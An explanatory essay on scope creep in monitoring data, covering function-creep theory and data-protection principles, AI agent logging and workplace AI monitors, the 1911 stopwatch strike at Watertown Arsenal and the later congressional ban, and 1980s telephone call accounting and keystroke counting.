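# Scope creep in the data that AI oversight and management systems collect

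## What scope creep in monitoring data is

Scope creep is the growth of a monitoring system beyond its stated purpose. The stated purpose is the reason given when collection began, either by the operator to the people it monitors or by a legislature in law. For example, engineers may keep a log to help them repair a program. Each line records a time, an action and the name of the logged-in user, which engineers need to find out why the program crashed. A manager who sorts the same lines by name can see how long and how fast each person worked, without installing anything new.

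A version of this has happened in American hospitals. Doctors there write notes in electronic health record software, and every certified product must keep an audit log of who views, edits or prints any part of a patient's record, so that auditors can check access. Researchers now also use these logs as a cheap way to measure clinicians' work, as *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* describes. Li, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity*, trace the audit logs to HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They took monthly measures of software use for 218,610 physicians from Epic, the software's maker, and trained a machine-learning model to predict which physicians finished the largest share of their charts on the day of the visit. One input was "pajama time", the minutes a doctor spends on documentation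 outside 7:00 a.m. to 5:20 p.m.

The data came without names, so the study rated nobody individually. But Li and colleagues suggest that managers could use thresholds like theirs to identify physicians who struggle with the software and offer them training or support, which would require names. The measures are also somewhat poorly suited to this use. When the model placed a physician's month in the top group, it was right about half the time, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that minutes spent on documentation don't measure the quality of the notes or of the care.

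### Five forms of growth

A monitoring system can expand by collecting more data, using the data for more purposes, giving more people access to it, extending the retention period (how long the operator keeps the data before deleting it), or monitoring more people. These changes often happen together, but distinguishing them is useful because a limit on one doesn't restrict the others. For example, a rule that deletes records after thirty days doesn't limit what a manager does with them on day ten.

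More data is probably the easiest form to miss, since it can come with the equipment. Sara Riso, in a research digest for Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, warns that digital surveillance tools can supply a wider range of information than anyone first intended. Kornweitz's example of a new use, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, is a company that starts tracking attendance with the system that controls workers' entry to its grounds. Longer retention matters mostly because it allows new inferences. A car park has to know how long a car stayed in order to charge for it, and *Resistance Technologies* (2025) points out that the same feature could reveal how often someone visits a hospital. The operator could infer this only by keeping the records after the driver has paid.

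Airline passenger records came to be used for more purposes and to cover more people. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the United States began processing them to look for terrorist threats. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) reports that other governments followed and that the EU's directive covers serious crime as well as terrorism.

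Involving a new organisation with a dataset can cause harm even before that organisation has read any of the data. Kornweitz describes how the World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector. The programme said that Palantir had no access to personal data, but Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and would retaliate.

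One dataset can have two uses without scope creep. The delivery company UPS uses sensor data from its vehicles both to schedule maintenance and to monitor its drivers, according to SHRM's *Can monitoring company vehicles drive safety*. If a company announces both uses at the start, the system's purpose is broad but has not grown. Drivers may still dislike the system for other reasons.

### Koops on function creep

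Academic writing mostly calls scope creep "function creep". The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term as a criticism but none had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. The proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. The change is imperceptibly transformative when each step looks like a little more of the same but the steps add up to a different kind of system. It is contestable because people might reasonably have objected if they had noticed it.

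To explain why people call some expansions function creep and others innovation, Koops argues in the working-paper version that function creep causes concern partly because of the change itself and partly because those involved have not sufficiently acknowledged that it needs discussion. So a change of function can be justified. According to Kornweitz, Koops wants operators to assess regularly what their system does and, if its function has changed, either to argue why the change fits the system's purpose or to take measures that make it more acceptable. Suppose a hospital told its physicians that it wanted to search the audit log for people who needed training, listened to their objections and barred any use in pay decisions. It would be expanding the log's scope openly, and the physicians would have a chance to challenge its argument if they thought it was a bad one.

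Scope creep, if it simply means growth beyond the stated purpose, is therefore a broader concept than Koops's. It includes growth that everyone noticed, and it doesn't imply that the growth was wrong.

Kornweitz argues that repurposing is normal for face recognition and similar systems, because developers build them to be adaptable. On this view, calling it "creep" makes everyone involved look better by implying that somebody had the system under control. De Vries (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about public policy in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?*, finding that policy instruments regularly end up serving purposes that nobody intended when they were developed. The prediction that systems will be repurposed seems right, but a stated purpose is still useful because without one nobody could show that anything had changed.

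*If we're serious about technology we need to stop creeping around* (2017), by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, describes "inverted function creep", in which designers plan for the widest possible use from the outset and collect as much data as they can under the broadest terms of service. A company that collects data "to improve our services" can hardly exceed that purpose, so on paper there is no scope creep. This is a reason to examine how broad the original purpose was as well as what happened later.

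A system can also change direction while its purpose stays the same, which *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) calls drift. An agency's software might keep doing the same overall job but do more to control claimants and less to support them. Comparing the software's purpose with its use would not reveal this change.

### Purpose limitation, data minimisation and contextual integrity

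Two principles of data protection law apply to scope creep. Purpose limitation bars an organisation from collecting personal data for one specified purpose and then using them for an incompatible one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". Secondary use, which is use for anything other than the stated purpose, is not automatically unlawful. *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) notes that European regulators have judged compatibility by factors such as the relation between the two purposes and what people could reasonably expect. Data minimisation allows an organisation to collect and keep only the personal data it needs for the purpose.

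Data minimisation covers which data an organisation collects and stores, and purpose limitation covers how it later uses them. A gate that only checks whether a badge is valid does not need to store the hour of each entry. If the company has a good reason to store the hour, such as knowing who is inside during a fire, it still needs a separate justification for using that record to dock the pay of people who arrive late. Both principles depend on how precisely the company states its purpose. Nobody can work out which data are necessary for an aim as vague as "security and efficiency".

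The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it follows the social norms of the context the information came from. An analyst describes the flow by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a patient who shares their own medical data with a doctor for a check-up. The patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the medical data are the type of information, and the check-up is the condition. They argue that an analysis that omits any of the five elements is inconclusive.

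Suppose the hospital's audit log passes from a privacy officer to a head of department. The log still lists the same physician's times and clicks, so a rule that looked only at how sensitive the data are would find no difference. The scheme does find one, because the recipient and the condition have both changed. The officer received the log to check for improper access, while the head of department wants to compare staff. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) criticises both privacy frameworks that look only at the type of data and the idea that AI can infer everything from everything. It uses the term "conceptual overfitting" for the habit of forcing a complex quality to fit data that represent it poorly. Judging a doctor by minutes of pajama time is arguably an example.

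An information flow that breaks an existing norm may still be judged acceptable. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe a further assessment of who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purpose of its context, such as patient care in a hospital. They also distinguish norms from law, since photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

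The weakness of comparing data collection with current expectations, at least for workplaces, is that norms change. Riso finds that employees are growing accustomed to monitoring, and that workers in the UK and Estonia may forgive intrusive practices more readily than workers in Germany. If people come to expect whatever their employer has been doing for five years, the comparison won't reveal how much monitoring has grown. The further assessment can detect some of that growth, but the stated purpose has the advantage of staying fixed.

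### AI that watches people, and tools that watch AI

An AI monitor is an AI system that watches people or other AI systems and flags or scores their behaviour. When the people are workers, its scores can feed algorithmic management, in which software does what a manager once did, such as assigning work and evaluating or disciplining workers. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports that such systems can determine workers' pay and whether their accounts stay open, often without a satisfactory explanation. The worker is the target from the start, so the operator can at least tell them what the monitoring is for.

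An AI-monitoring tool is any tool that records what an AI system does. Because people give AI systems instructions and files, the tool often records information about people too. The records are especially full for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long chains of actions on someone's behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, its use of other software, its outputs and its reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Without such logs, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what an agent did. But the inputs include whatever the user typed. A complete log may also hold personal data that the agent looked up, which makes the log a valuable target for attackers, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns.

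More logging does not necessarily increase accountability. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that agent records are mostly for debugging. A record may show that the agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. Meanwhile, developers and auditors may gain access to workers' actions and private files that they don't need to see. The paper proposes keeping one common record and deriving limited views from it, each for a definite purpose, so that someone settling a dispute receives only the evidence needed to settle it.

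A record of a tool's use can easily become a measure of its user. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant. Query counts bunched at the threshold, and 31 percent of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

### Why the data spread

Storing data is cheap, whereas deleting them requires someone to make a decision they may later have to defend. The bigger saving comes from reusing data instead of collecting more. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* lists the advantages of the audit log in a hospital's patient-monitoring system: anyone with legitimate access can retrieve it within minutes, at no cost and without involving the IT department, and its time stamps show when a clinician silenced an alarm. Observing clinicians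 directly is slow and expensive, and surveys are biased by people's wish to give acceptable answers, so a hospital that already has the log will naturally use it instead.

Methods of analysis can also be repurposed. *The irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who says that techniques for assessing credit risk and detecting fraud can also be used to hunt for terrorists. He says this makes repurposing "all but irresistible".

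It is also hard to rule out a future use for the data. Nobody can know in advance which line of an agent's log will explain an accident next year. Some unplanned uses are good, such as a study that finds a way to reduce doctors' evening work. An operator who deletes data early gives up these possible benefits, while the people recorded in the data bear most of the risk of keeping it.

### Four questions for each case

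The same four questions apply to a stopwatch in a government arsenal and to an AI agent's log: what purpose did the operator state, what did the system collect, what limit did anyone set, and what, if anything, changed that limit?

The purpose of collection should be taken from a notice, contract or statute that dates from when collection began, because a purpose that an operator formulates later tends to cover whatever the system has come to do. The data collected includes what the system picked up by accident. Limits include statutes, union agreements, managers' promises and technical restrictions, and different pressures can weaken each of them. Sometimes the law itself changes. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses a Chinese scheme for tracing AI agents, considers an authority that may at first trace agents only for serious crime but later extends tracing to administrative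 infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Requiring legal process for each trace helps only as long as the list of admissible grounds stays short, and the paper concedes that no technical protocol can keep it short.

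## The stopwatch at Watertown Arsenal

In the summer of 1911, the molders at Watertown Arsenal, a United States Army factory near Boston, walked out after a man came into their foundry with a stopwatch. He was there to do time study, a method that the engineer Frederick W. Taylor had developed in the 1880s at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia. Taylor said he wanted to find out how much work a person could properly do in a day. According to Drury's *Scientific Management* (1915), Taylor believed that the men at Midvale produced about a third of what they could, and that managers couldn't hold anyone to a full day's work without knowing how much work that was.

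### How time study sets a task

Taylor described the method in *Shop Management* (1903), in a passage that *Time Study* (2024) reprints. The observer first splits a job into elements, the smallest pieces of work worth timing separately. In moving earth with a wheelbarrow, these include filling the barrow, wheeling it full, tipping it out and bringing it back empty. The observer times each element repeatedly and on several workers, then averages the times for each element and adds up the averages. The final figure also includes an allowance for rest and unavoidable delays, about 27 percent of the time in the wheelbarrow example. Management then sets that time as the task and attaches a rate of pay to it.

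Timing the elements of a job instead of the whole job makes the results reusable. Wheeling a full barrow takes as long with clay as with sand, so an observer who has already studied sand only needs to time filling the barrow with clay. Taylor wanted observers to build tables they could use to predict the time for almost any job in a trade. His associate Sanford Thompson spent six years timing eight building trades to do this. A measurement of one labourer could therefore help set the task of another whom Thompson had never met.

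Later textbooks added a pace rating, the observer's judgement of how fast the worker was going compared with a normal pace. Suppose a job has three elements, which take 0.12, 0.30 and 0.08 minutes, or 0.50 minutes in total. If the observer rates the worker at 110 percent, a worker at normal pace would need 0.50 × 1.10 = 0.55 minutes. A 15 percent allowance for rest and delays brings this to 0.55 × 1.15 = 0.6325 minutes a piece, or about 95 pieces an hour.

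Only the 0.50 comes from the watch, though the target looks equally precise whatever rating the observer chooses. If the observer had thought the same worker was going at a normal pace, the rating would have been 100 percent and the target about 104 pieces an hour. At a rating of 120 percent, the target would have been 87.

A planner can use the rate of 95 pieces an hour to work out that an order for 1,900 pieces will take one worker about 20 hours. The pay office can divide an hourly wage by the same rate to get a price per piece. A foreman can multiply it by eight and demand about 760 pieces a day, then reprimand someone who makes 640 for working at 84 percent. The foreman needs no further data for this, because the rate used to schedule the order can also be used to identify slow workers.

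Taylor wrote that he did not believe in spying, and that if the results would affect the workers under observation, it was generally best to tell them about the timing and its purpose. He made an exception where telling a worker would only cause a row and the results would not affect that worker personally. For these cases, he recommended Thompson's "watch book", which looked like a pocket notebook and hid up to three stopwatches in its cover. But the results could easily come to affect the worker timed in secret, because the purpose of timing an element was to set tasks for anyone who did similar work.

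### The strike in the foundry

Watertown made gun carriages for coastal defence. General William Crozier, who ran the Army's arsenals as Chief of Ordnance, admired Taylor's system and decided to try it there. Taylor's associate Carl Barth began in June 1909 and spent about two years reorganising the plant before the arsenal offered its first bonus in May 1911.

According to Drury, the arsenal calculated the bonus from an allowed time, which was the time the stopwatch study showed a job to need plus two-thirds. For every minute a worker saved from the allowed time, the arsenal paid half a minute's extra wages. A job that needed 30 minutes got an allowance of 50, so a worker who finished it in 30 saved 20 minutes and earned ten minutes' extra pay, a third on top of the ordinary wage. A worker who took longer than 50 minutes still received the full day rate.

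*Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (Westlander, 2020) describes what followed, drawing on Robert Kanigel's biography of Taylor. Dwight Merrick, a time-study specialist trained by Taylor, timed the machine shop without any protest and then moved on to the foundry. There he timed Hendry, a molder with twenty years' experience, making a part called a pommel. Merrick concluded that Hendry would have to make one every 24 minutes to earn a bonus of a third, and that at 40 minutes he would earn only his ordinary wage. This is the same formula, since 40 is two-thirds more than 24. Hendry objected that even 40 minutes was too short. A manager offered 50, the time Hendry had taken before Merrick came, but by then a workmate had secretly timed Hendry too and got 44.

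The workmate had presumably measured how long the job took, while Merrick had estimated how long it ought to take. To make that estimate, Merrick had to decide which movements were unnecessary, and he was not a molder. Another experienced man accused Merrick of making false claims and refused to be observed. Twenty-four molders then wrote to the head of the arsenal. They called the stopwatch "the limit of our endurance", said it was humiliating to men who had always given the government their best, and asked him to stop the practice at once.

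The next day the man who had refused quarrelled with Merrick and lost his job, and the other molders walked out with him. They stayed out for less than a week. Crozier suspected that union agitation against the system at the Rock Island arsenal had encouraged them. That is possible, although Westlander reports that the strikers had not told their own union branch in Boston.

The molders went back to work and the arsenal continued its time studies. On August 21, the House of Representatives set up a special committee to investigate, chaired by William B. Wilson, a former coal miner and union official. Workers complained about how the arsenal set the time for breaks, and said that its standards made no allowance for dangerous steps that a careful man takes slowly. They also disliked being watched. "Every time I turn I find a man with a watch watching me," one said, adding that it would make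 him too nervous to know what he was doing.

There is little sign that the arsenal later used the times for anything it had not announced. In May 1913, 210 of its 600 employees did some work for bonuses, and machinists on such jobs earned on average 24 percent more than the day rate. That September, Crozier said the arsenal had not discharged anyone for failing to earn a bonus. He was defending his own policy, but the pay figures are official and Drury accepts them. The arsenal did extend the system from one workshop to several, but it did so openly.

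It is also unclear how many of the workers wanted to be rid of the system. In June 1913, 349 Watertown employees petitioned against it, but in January 1915 several hundred at the Frankford Arsenal petitioned to keep their version. Drury thinks that people above or outside the workforce almost certainly inspired both petitions. One Watertown employee wrote to a senator that everyone who signed the petition, except the people who drew it up, had either not read it or signed to be agreeable.

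### Taylor's defence

Taylor testified before Wilson's committee in January 1912. He said that scientific management, as he now called his system, required a "complete mental revolution" in which workers and managers stopped fighting over how to divide the profits and worked together to enlarge them. He denied that it consisted of timing people or of any other device. Time study, he argued, served both sides because it replaced their opinions of a fair day's work with a measurement. He said output would rise and wages would rise with it.

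Crozier made a more practical version of this argument in his report for 1912. He thought workers would have much better grounds for bargaining over pay once a time study had shown how long a job took. This seems right, but only if the workers can see the study and dispute it.

Wilson asked what would protect a worker if management misused its knowledge. Taylor replied that the worker could refuse to work at the set pace, and that under his system the two sides were "the best of friends" anyway. When Wilson asked how Taylor calculated the time for interruptions, Taylor said it was done "through a very careful study". In Taylor's view, a system that a manager abused was no longer scientific management. *Frederick W. Taylor* (Copley, 1923) reprints an exchange in which Wilson asked whether employers who wanted greater profits would voluntarily follow the golden rule, and Taylor answered, "If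 they had any sense, they would".

This is a weak safeguard. A man at Watertown who refused even to let Merrick observe him lost his job the next day. Defining scientific management so that it excludes every abuse protects the system's reputation, but not a worker whose employer has bought a stopwatch. Nelson (1992) writes in *A Mental Revolution* that many machine shop owners adopted time study and incentive pay, without the rest of Taylor's system, to raise output and to draw their employees away from the unions. The second aim has nothing to do with finding out how long a job takes.

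Measurement also couldn't settle how to share the gains. American Heritage's *Frederick Winslow Taylor* quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair on Taylor's best-known success, in which labourers at Bethlehem Steel went from loading 12.5 tons of pig iron a day to loading 47, while their pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. They did nearly four times the work for 61 percent more money, a figure that did not come from timing the work. Taylor answered that experiments, which he did not describe, had shown that many such men became "shiftless, extravagant and dissipated" if their pay rose much more than that.

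The committee reported that the system was too new for it to judge the effects on health and pay, and it recommended no legislation. Crozier and Drury both read this as a point in the system's favour, but it meant only that the committee lacked evidence.

### Hoxie's inquiry

Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, looked for that evidence on behalf of the federal Commission on Industrial Relations. He and two advisers, one representing employers and the other unions, visited shops that used scientific management, and he published his conclusions in *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915). The book gives Hoxie's own views, although people often call it the commission's report. Later scholars have criticised his research methods.

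Hoxie found that practice differed greatly from one shop to the next and often had little to do with Taylor's theory. He also found that time study was not the objective procedure Taylor claimed, because the result depended on which workers the observer chose to time, how many readings he took and threw out, how large an allowance he added, and what the employer wanted. Hoxie thought time study had some use, but he denied that it could put the setting of tasks beyond dispute. He called the consultants who sold quick versions of the system "industrial patent medicine men".

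The historian Daniel Nelson (1974) later found similarly, in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, that what factories introduced bore only a superficial resemblance to what Taylor and his disciples described. This gap matters for any limit that a designer builds into a monitoring method. Taylor's promises about open timing and stable pay were part of his full system, and an employer who adopted only the stopwatch could leave them out.

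### Why workers hold back output

Taylor promised that employers would not cut the rate of pay, which was the promise they had the most reason to break. Workers at Midvale had learned to expect cuts before he timed them. They were on piecework, and Drury says they were afraid to let management guess how much they could produce.

The fear is reasonable, as some invented figures show. Suppose the job with a target of 95 pieces an hour pays 40 cents per hundred, so a worker who meets the target earns 38 cents an hour. The worker then finds a better way to hold the part and can make 120 an hour, earning 48 cents. After four weeks the employer notices, times the job again and cuts the price so that 120 pieces earn 38 cents. The worker now has to make 26 percent more than the old target for the same money, and would earn only 30 cents by going back to 95.

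A colleague who discovers the same trick but never goes above 100 pieces earns 40 cents an hour, and nobody cuts the price. The fast worker earns 8 cents an hour more for four weeks and 2 cents less from then on. After twenty weeks the two have earned the same total, and from then on the slower worker is ahead, having had the easier job throughout. The fast worker has also made things worse for everyone else on the job, which is why workmates pressure people who produce too much.

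Stanley Mathewson, in *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* (1931), found that workers limited their output even without a union to organise it, and that foremen sometimes helped them. The sociologist Donald Roy observed the same practice while working as a drill operator in a machine shop in 1944 and 1945. In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), he describes how workers on well-paid jobs stopped when they had earned about $1.25 an hour, because they expected a cut in the piece rate if they turned in more. On badly paid jobs, where they had no hope of a decent bonus, they worked slowly and collected the guaranteed 85 cents. Their earnings therefore fell into two clusters, and management could not tell from either how fast anyone could work.

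This behaviour distorts the data in two ways. Production records show the ceiling that workers have agreed on, much as the query counts at the medical-device company bunched at the required 200. The stopwatch readings are also too long, because a worker who knows what the timing is for will slow down. Suppose the three elements now take 0.60 minutes instead of 0.50. If the observer doesn't notice and still rates the pace at 110 percent, the target falls from 95 pieces an hour to 79. An observer who suspects the worker has slowed down can lower the rating to about 92 percent and get back to 95, but that rating depends on a guess about how much the worker is holding back.

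So using the measurements to cut pay destroys their value for planning, a use workers had little reason to oppose. Taylor understood very well that pay cuts would do this, and he promised that a scientifically set rate would never need to change, but an employer could always find a reason to time the job again.

### What Congress banned

In March 1915 the House pushed a ban through a reluctant Senate by attaching it to the Army and Navy appropriation bills. The ban was due to take effect on July 1, but the War Department began to remove the system before then. The ban's wording appears in the Navy appropriation act of August 1916 (U.S. Congress, 1916). The act's money could not pay any officer, manager, foreman or other person in charge of a government employee's work while that person made a time study of the employee's job or movements "with a stop watch or other time-measuring device",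 or had someone else make one. Nor could it pay an employee any "premium or bonus or cash reward" on top of regular wages, except for suggestions that improved a government plant or made it cheaper to run.

The ban created no criminal offense and did not apply to private employers. It also left most of Taylor's system legal in the arsenals, including work planning, standard tools and written instructions. Managers could still set daily tasks and discipline people for being slow. To decide how long a job should take, they could ask a foreman or look up the cards recording earlier jobs. That was roughly the method Taylor had set out to replace in 1883, when he complained of having to search old time records and guess. They could also consult times measured elsewhere. Nelson (1992) notes that Taylor had hired Thompson to work out standard times for sale to employers. The 1916 wording also did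 not require an arsenal to throw away any times it already had.

Drury thought that objecting to time study in itself would be trifling, since no athlete feels humiliated when somebody times a race. Workers, he wrote, found its purpose odious. If he was right, Congress aimed at the wrong thing. The one use it did forbid, the bonus, had raised the machinists' pay by 24 percent. Managers who had a number from another source could still use it in ways that hurt workers, such as setting a harder daily task or dismissing someone for slowness. Today warehouse computers can set work rates from the scans workers already make, without an observer or a watch.

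Banning an instrument has some merit, though. Anybody in the foundry could see whether Merrick was holding a stopwatch, but the molders would have needed to know what went on in the office to check that nobody was using his figures to discipline people. Drury's athlete has also chosen to race. The ban stopped the watching itself, which the molders' letter had complained about along with its results.

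A union agreement could directly limit how time measurements were used. David Van Alstyne, a manager, told the Commission on Industrial Relations about one he had made with molders and blacksmiths. A demonstrator showed how long each job took, and that time became the standard if nobody objected. The shop committee could challenge a standard at any time, and if it could not agree with the shop's managers, the dispute went to Van Alstyne and the head of the union. They never had to settle one. This is only one example, and Van Alstyne was describing his own agreement, but it kept the measurement and gave the workers some control over how it was used.

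Each proviso covered only the money in its own act, so the congressional ban lasted only as long as Congress kept repeating it. Histories of time study usually say that it ended in 1949, when Congress left the words out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 4839* (1949), a bill from May of that year, is consistent with this date but doesn't prove it. The bill would have forbidden the Navy to hire any outside person or firm to time its employees' jobs with a stopwatch, and barred bonuses with the same exception for suggestions. Its sponsor, Representative Fogarty, may have been trying to replace a protection that was disappearing. He may also have noticed that the old wording, which dealt with the pay of supervisors, did not mention contractors.

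The most likely reason the ban ended is that its supporters had lost interest, though the reason is less certain than the date. According to American Heritage, unions had largely stopped opposing Taylor's ideas within a few years of his death in 1915, and asked only for a say in what counted as a fair day's work.

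## Telephone logs and keystroke counts in the 1980s

A computer that processes office work can also time it, so an employer no longer needs an observer to measure how fast someone works. By the mid-1980s, a committee and a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives were worried enough about this to ask the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, to study it. The resulting report, *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), covers computer counts of office work, supervisors listening in on employees' calls to customers, and records of the telephone numbers that employees dialled.

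### Measurement as a by-product

A Midwestern bank started monitoring its staff more or less by accident. Its data-processing department had installed a "black box" to measure the computer's response time and check whether other departments were getting the service it had promised. For every inquiry or transaction, the box recorded the time, type, duration, terminal and user. The department sent itemised reports to managers, who found they could also use the reports to schedule staff, argue for new equipment and see how long each employee took over a transaction. By 1986 at least some departments were using them to monitor work.

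The box probably didn't need to record who was using the computer to measure its speed. Without the user's identity, managers could still have planned schedules from the reports, but comparing clerks would have been harder.

An automatic call distributor, which sends each incoming call to a free agent, has to track who is on the telephone and who is waiting. It therefore records when every call starts and ends, and software only has to sort these times by agent to produce a report on each one. In a sample report from one manufacturer's manual, Susannah has taken five calls averaging 120 seconds and Bill four averaging 54. A manager can add up such figures to decide whether to hire more people, or can ask Susannah why her calls take so long. Her callers may have had harder questions, which the report does not record.

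Keystrokes were even simpler to count, because most data-entry systems came equipped to do it. The count was an obvious measure of output for operators whose job was to type figures from paper forms. Insurance software tallied the claims each examiner finished in a day. The Office of Technology Assessment listed several conditions that favour monitoring, including that a firm already collected information about transactions for other purposes.

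### The number of monitored workers

Nobody had reliable figures on how many people this affected. Alan Westin, who surveyed offices for the Office of Technology Assessment, thought employers were using computer statistics to evaluate 20 to 35 percent of clerical workers, or four to six million people. Professional, technical and managerial workers might add another one or two million, for a total of five to eight million. The Office's summary gives the figure as "around 6 million".

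The seven million figure probably comes from adding the two groups differently. Senator Paul Simon of Illinois did something like this at a 1991 hearing on workplace monitoring, published as the U.S. Senate's *Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act* (1992). He called six million a conservative estimate and said professionals and managers would add to it, but six million was already the upper end of the range for clerical workers. "About six million" is the right figure to quote, if given with a wide margin of error.

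At the same hearing 9to5, an association of working women, put the number of monitored workers at 25 million, about 10 million of whom had evaluations based on computer results. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. The Office of Technology Assessment counted only people whose employers used the statistics to evaluate them individually. It left out the records that nearly every organisation with a large computer kept for security, auditing or dividing up costs. A specialist in the health insurance industry told its researchers that computers collected some statistics on about 80 percent of the industry's workers, but that firms used the statistics to measure individual performance for only about 20 percent. For the other 60 percent, employers could have begun individual monitoring without collecting anything new.

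Westin surveyed 110 organisations in 1982–84 and returned to them in 1985–86. The share that used computer measurements to evaluate individual employees had not risen, and a majority now had a more formal system for setting standards and letting employees see their results. Two years is a short time, but this is some evidence that employers don't always use whatever data they have.

### What the telephone system recorded

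Telephone call accounting is the clearest case of a system whose records had more uses than its buyers needed. A device attached to the office telephone system recorded each call's extension, number dialled, date, time, duration and estimated cost, and software sorted the records by employee, department or destination. The system did not record what anybody said. Police gathered much the same information about suspects with a device called a pen register.

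Employers bought call accounting systems mainly to control costs. After the American telephone industry was deregulated, they had to choose among many carriers and types of line, and records of past calls helped them decide. They could also check the telephone company's bill against their own records. A law firm could charge each client for the calls made on its case. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, manufacturers sold about 19,600 stand-alone systems in 1985, for about $206 million, and the market was growing by about half each year.

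Vendors also promised to expose personal calls. Trade magazines and advertisements described a secretary who called her mother long-distance every lunchtime and listened to a soap opera on her mother's television for an hour. Such stories helped sell the systems, but the records did seem to affect behaviour. One financial firm had no call accounting for several months while it changed telephone systems, and the number of calls rose dramatically. When the new system was running, the firm sent all employees a reminder of its policy with a list of recent calls from their own telephones. Call volume fell back to its old level without further action.

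Telephone logs are revealing because they include the number dialled. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that calls to a collection agency might suggest debt, calls to a counsellor might suggest psychological or marital trouble, and calls to a competitor might suggest that the employee is looking for another job. A call to a newspaper may identify the source of a leak. An employer can work out whether it has enough telephone lines just from how many calls are made and how long they last. Checking a bill does require the numbers dialled, but nobody needs to study one person's calls over several months to do it.

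### Uses on record and uses feared

The federal government had been collecting such data for at least ten years. The General Services Administration, which ran the government's long-distance network, recorded details of one call in five to calculate each department's bill. It also sent the records to the departments, some of which hardly looked at them. At the Department of Education, the printout ran to more than 1,000 pages a month, and some reports sat for months in unopened boxes. The records were inconvenient to use, which protected employees' privacy, but better software would remove that protection.

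In 1985 the government announced an audit of personal calls on its long-distance lines, where such calls were illegal. Investigators sampled the billing records and called the numbers listed to ask whether anyone there did business with the agency that had placed the call. They classified 33.6 percent of the sampled calls from the government network to outside telephones as unofficial. A simple extrapolation put the cost of personal calls at about $118 million a year, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that the estimate was rough because the audit covered only the Washington area.

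The audit was a secondary use of billing data, but the government announced it and Congress had a chance to object. Other uses were less open. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted a *New York Times* report that in 1982 investigators at the Environmental Protection Agency had secretly examined long-distance records to learn whether Hugh Kaufman, an employee whose disclosures had led to the removal of most of the agency's top officials, had talked to news organisations. Telephone records were also important in an investigation of Commerce Department employees suspected of insider trading. Several employees had to repay the government for long-distance calls as a result.

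When the audit was announced, unions feared that agencies would use the results to harass their members, and others expected managers to single out workers they disliked for punishment. Both were predictions, but the second had a sound basis. If a third of calls broke the rules, a large share of the workforce had probably broken them, and a manager with a complete list could choose whom to accuse. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that call records could be used to harass union organisers, but it did not report finding that this had happened.

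Representatives Don Edwards and Patricia Schroeder asked the White House budget office who would see the data and what would prevent it from being used against whistleblowers. The office's deputy director, Joseph Wright, replied that only the inspectors general and their staff would have access, and that the audit would count calls to the press, Congress and public interest groups as official business. He conceded that there were "no absolute guarantees". Edwards and Schroeder welcomed the assurances but pointed out that the government could still find out who had called whom. This seems to be the weak point of the arrangement, because it limited what the auditors did with the records but left the same information in them.

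Employers could also control telephone costs in ways that relied less on call records. A telephone system could block expensive calls, or sound a tone after five minutes to remind callers of the time. New York State, which also used call accounting, gave only 60,000 long-distance codes to the 200,000 employees at the sites its telephone system served, and most of the codes restricted where the holder could call. Some federal agencies practised data minimisation by programming their equipment to report the time and length of local calls but not the number dialled. If an employer did need detailed records, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that telephone managers, and perhaps inspectors general, keep them out of reach of the employees' own supervisors.

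It also used the word "leakiness" for the underlying problem, that information gathered for one reason can serve another. It described call records as leaky and keystroke counts as relatively "tight", because a keystroke count has little use outside the job. That is true of a daily total, but if the system also stores the time of each keystroke, the gaps show when an operator left the desk and for how long, and a supervisor may start asking why.

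### Options for Congress

No law required private employers to tell employees that their keystrokes were being counted or their long-distance calls logged. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricted pen registers but exempted devices that a customer used for ordinary cost accounting. Federal employees had somewhat more protection because the Privacy Act of 1974 could give them a right to see and correct records about themselves.

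The Office of Technology Assessment offered Congress three options. Congress could leave the matter to employers and workers. It could pay for research into whether monitoring caused stress, and regulate if it did. Or it could legislate straight away, either creating general rights at work or dealing with particular practices such as call accounting. One version of the third option would have let employers collect any performance data they liked, provided that employees could see and correct it.

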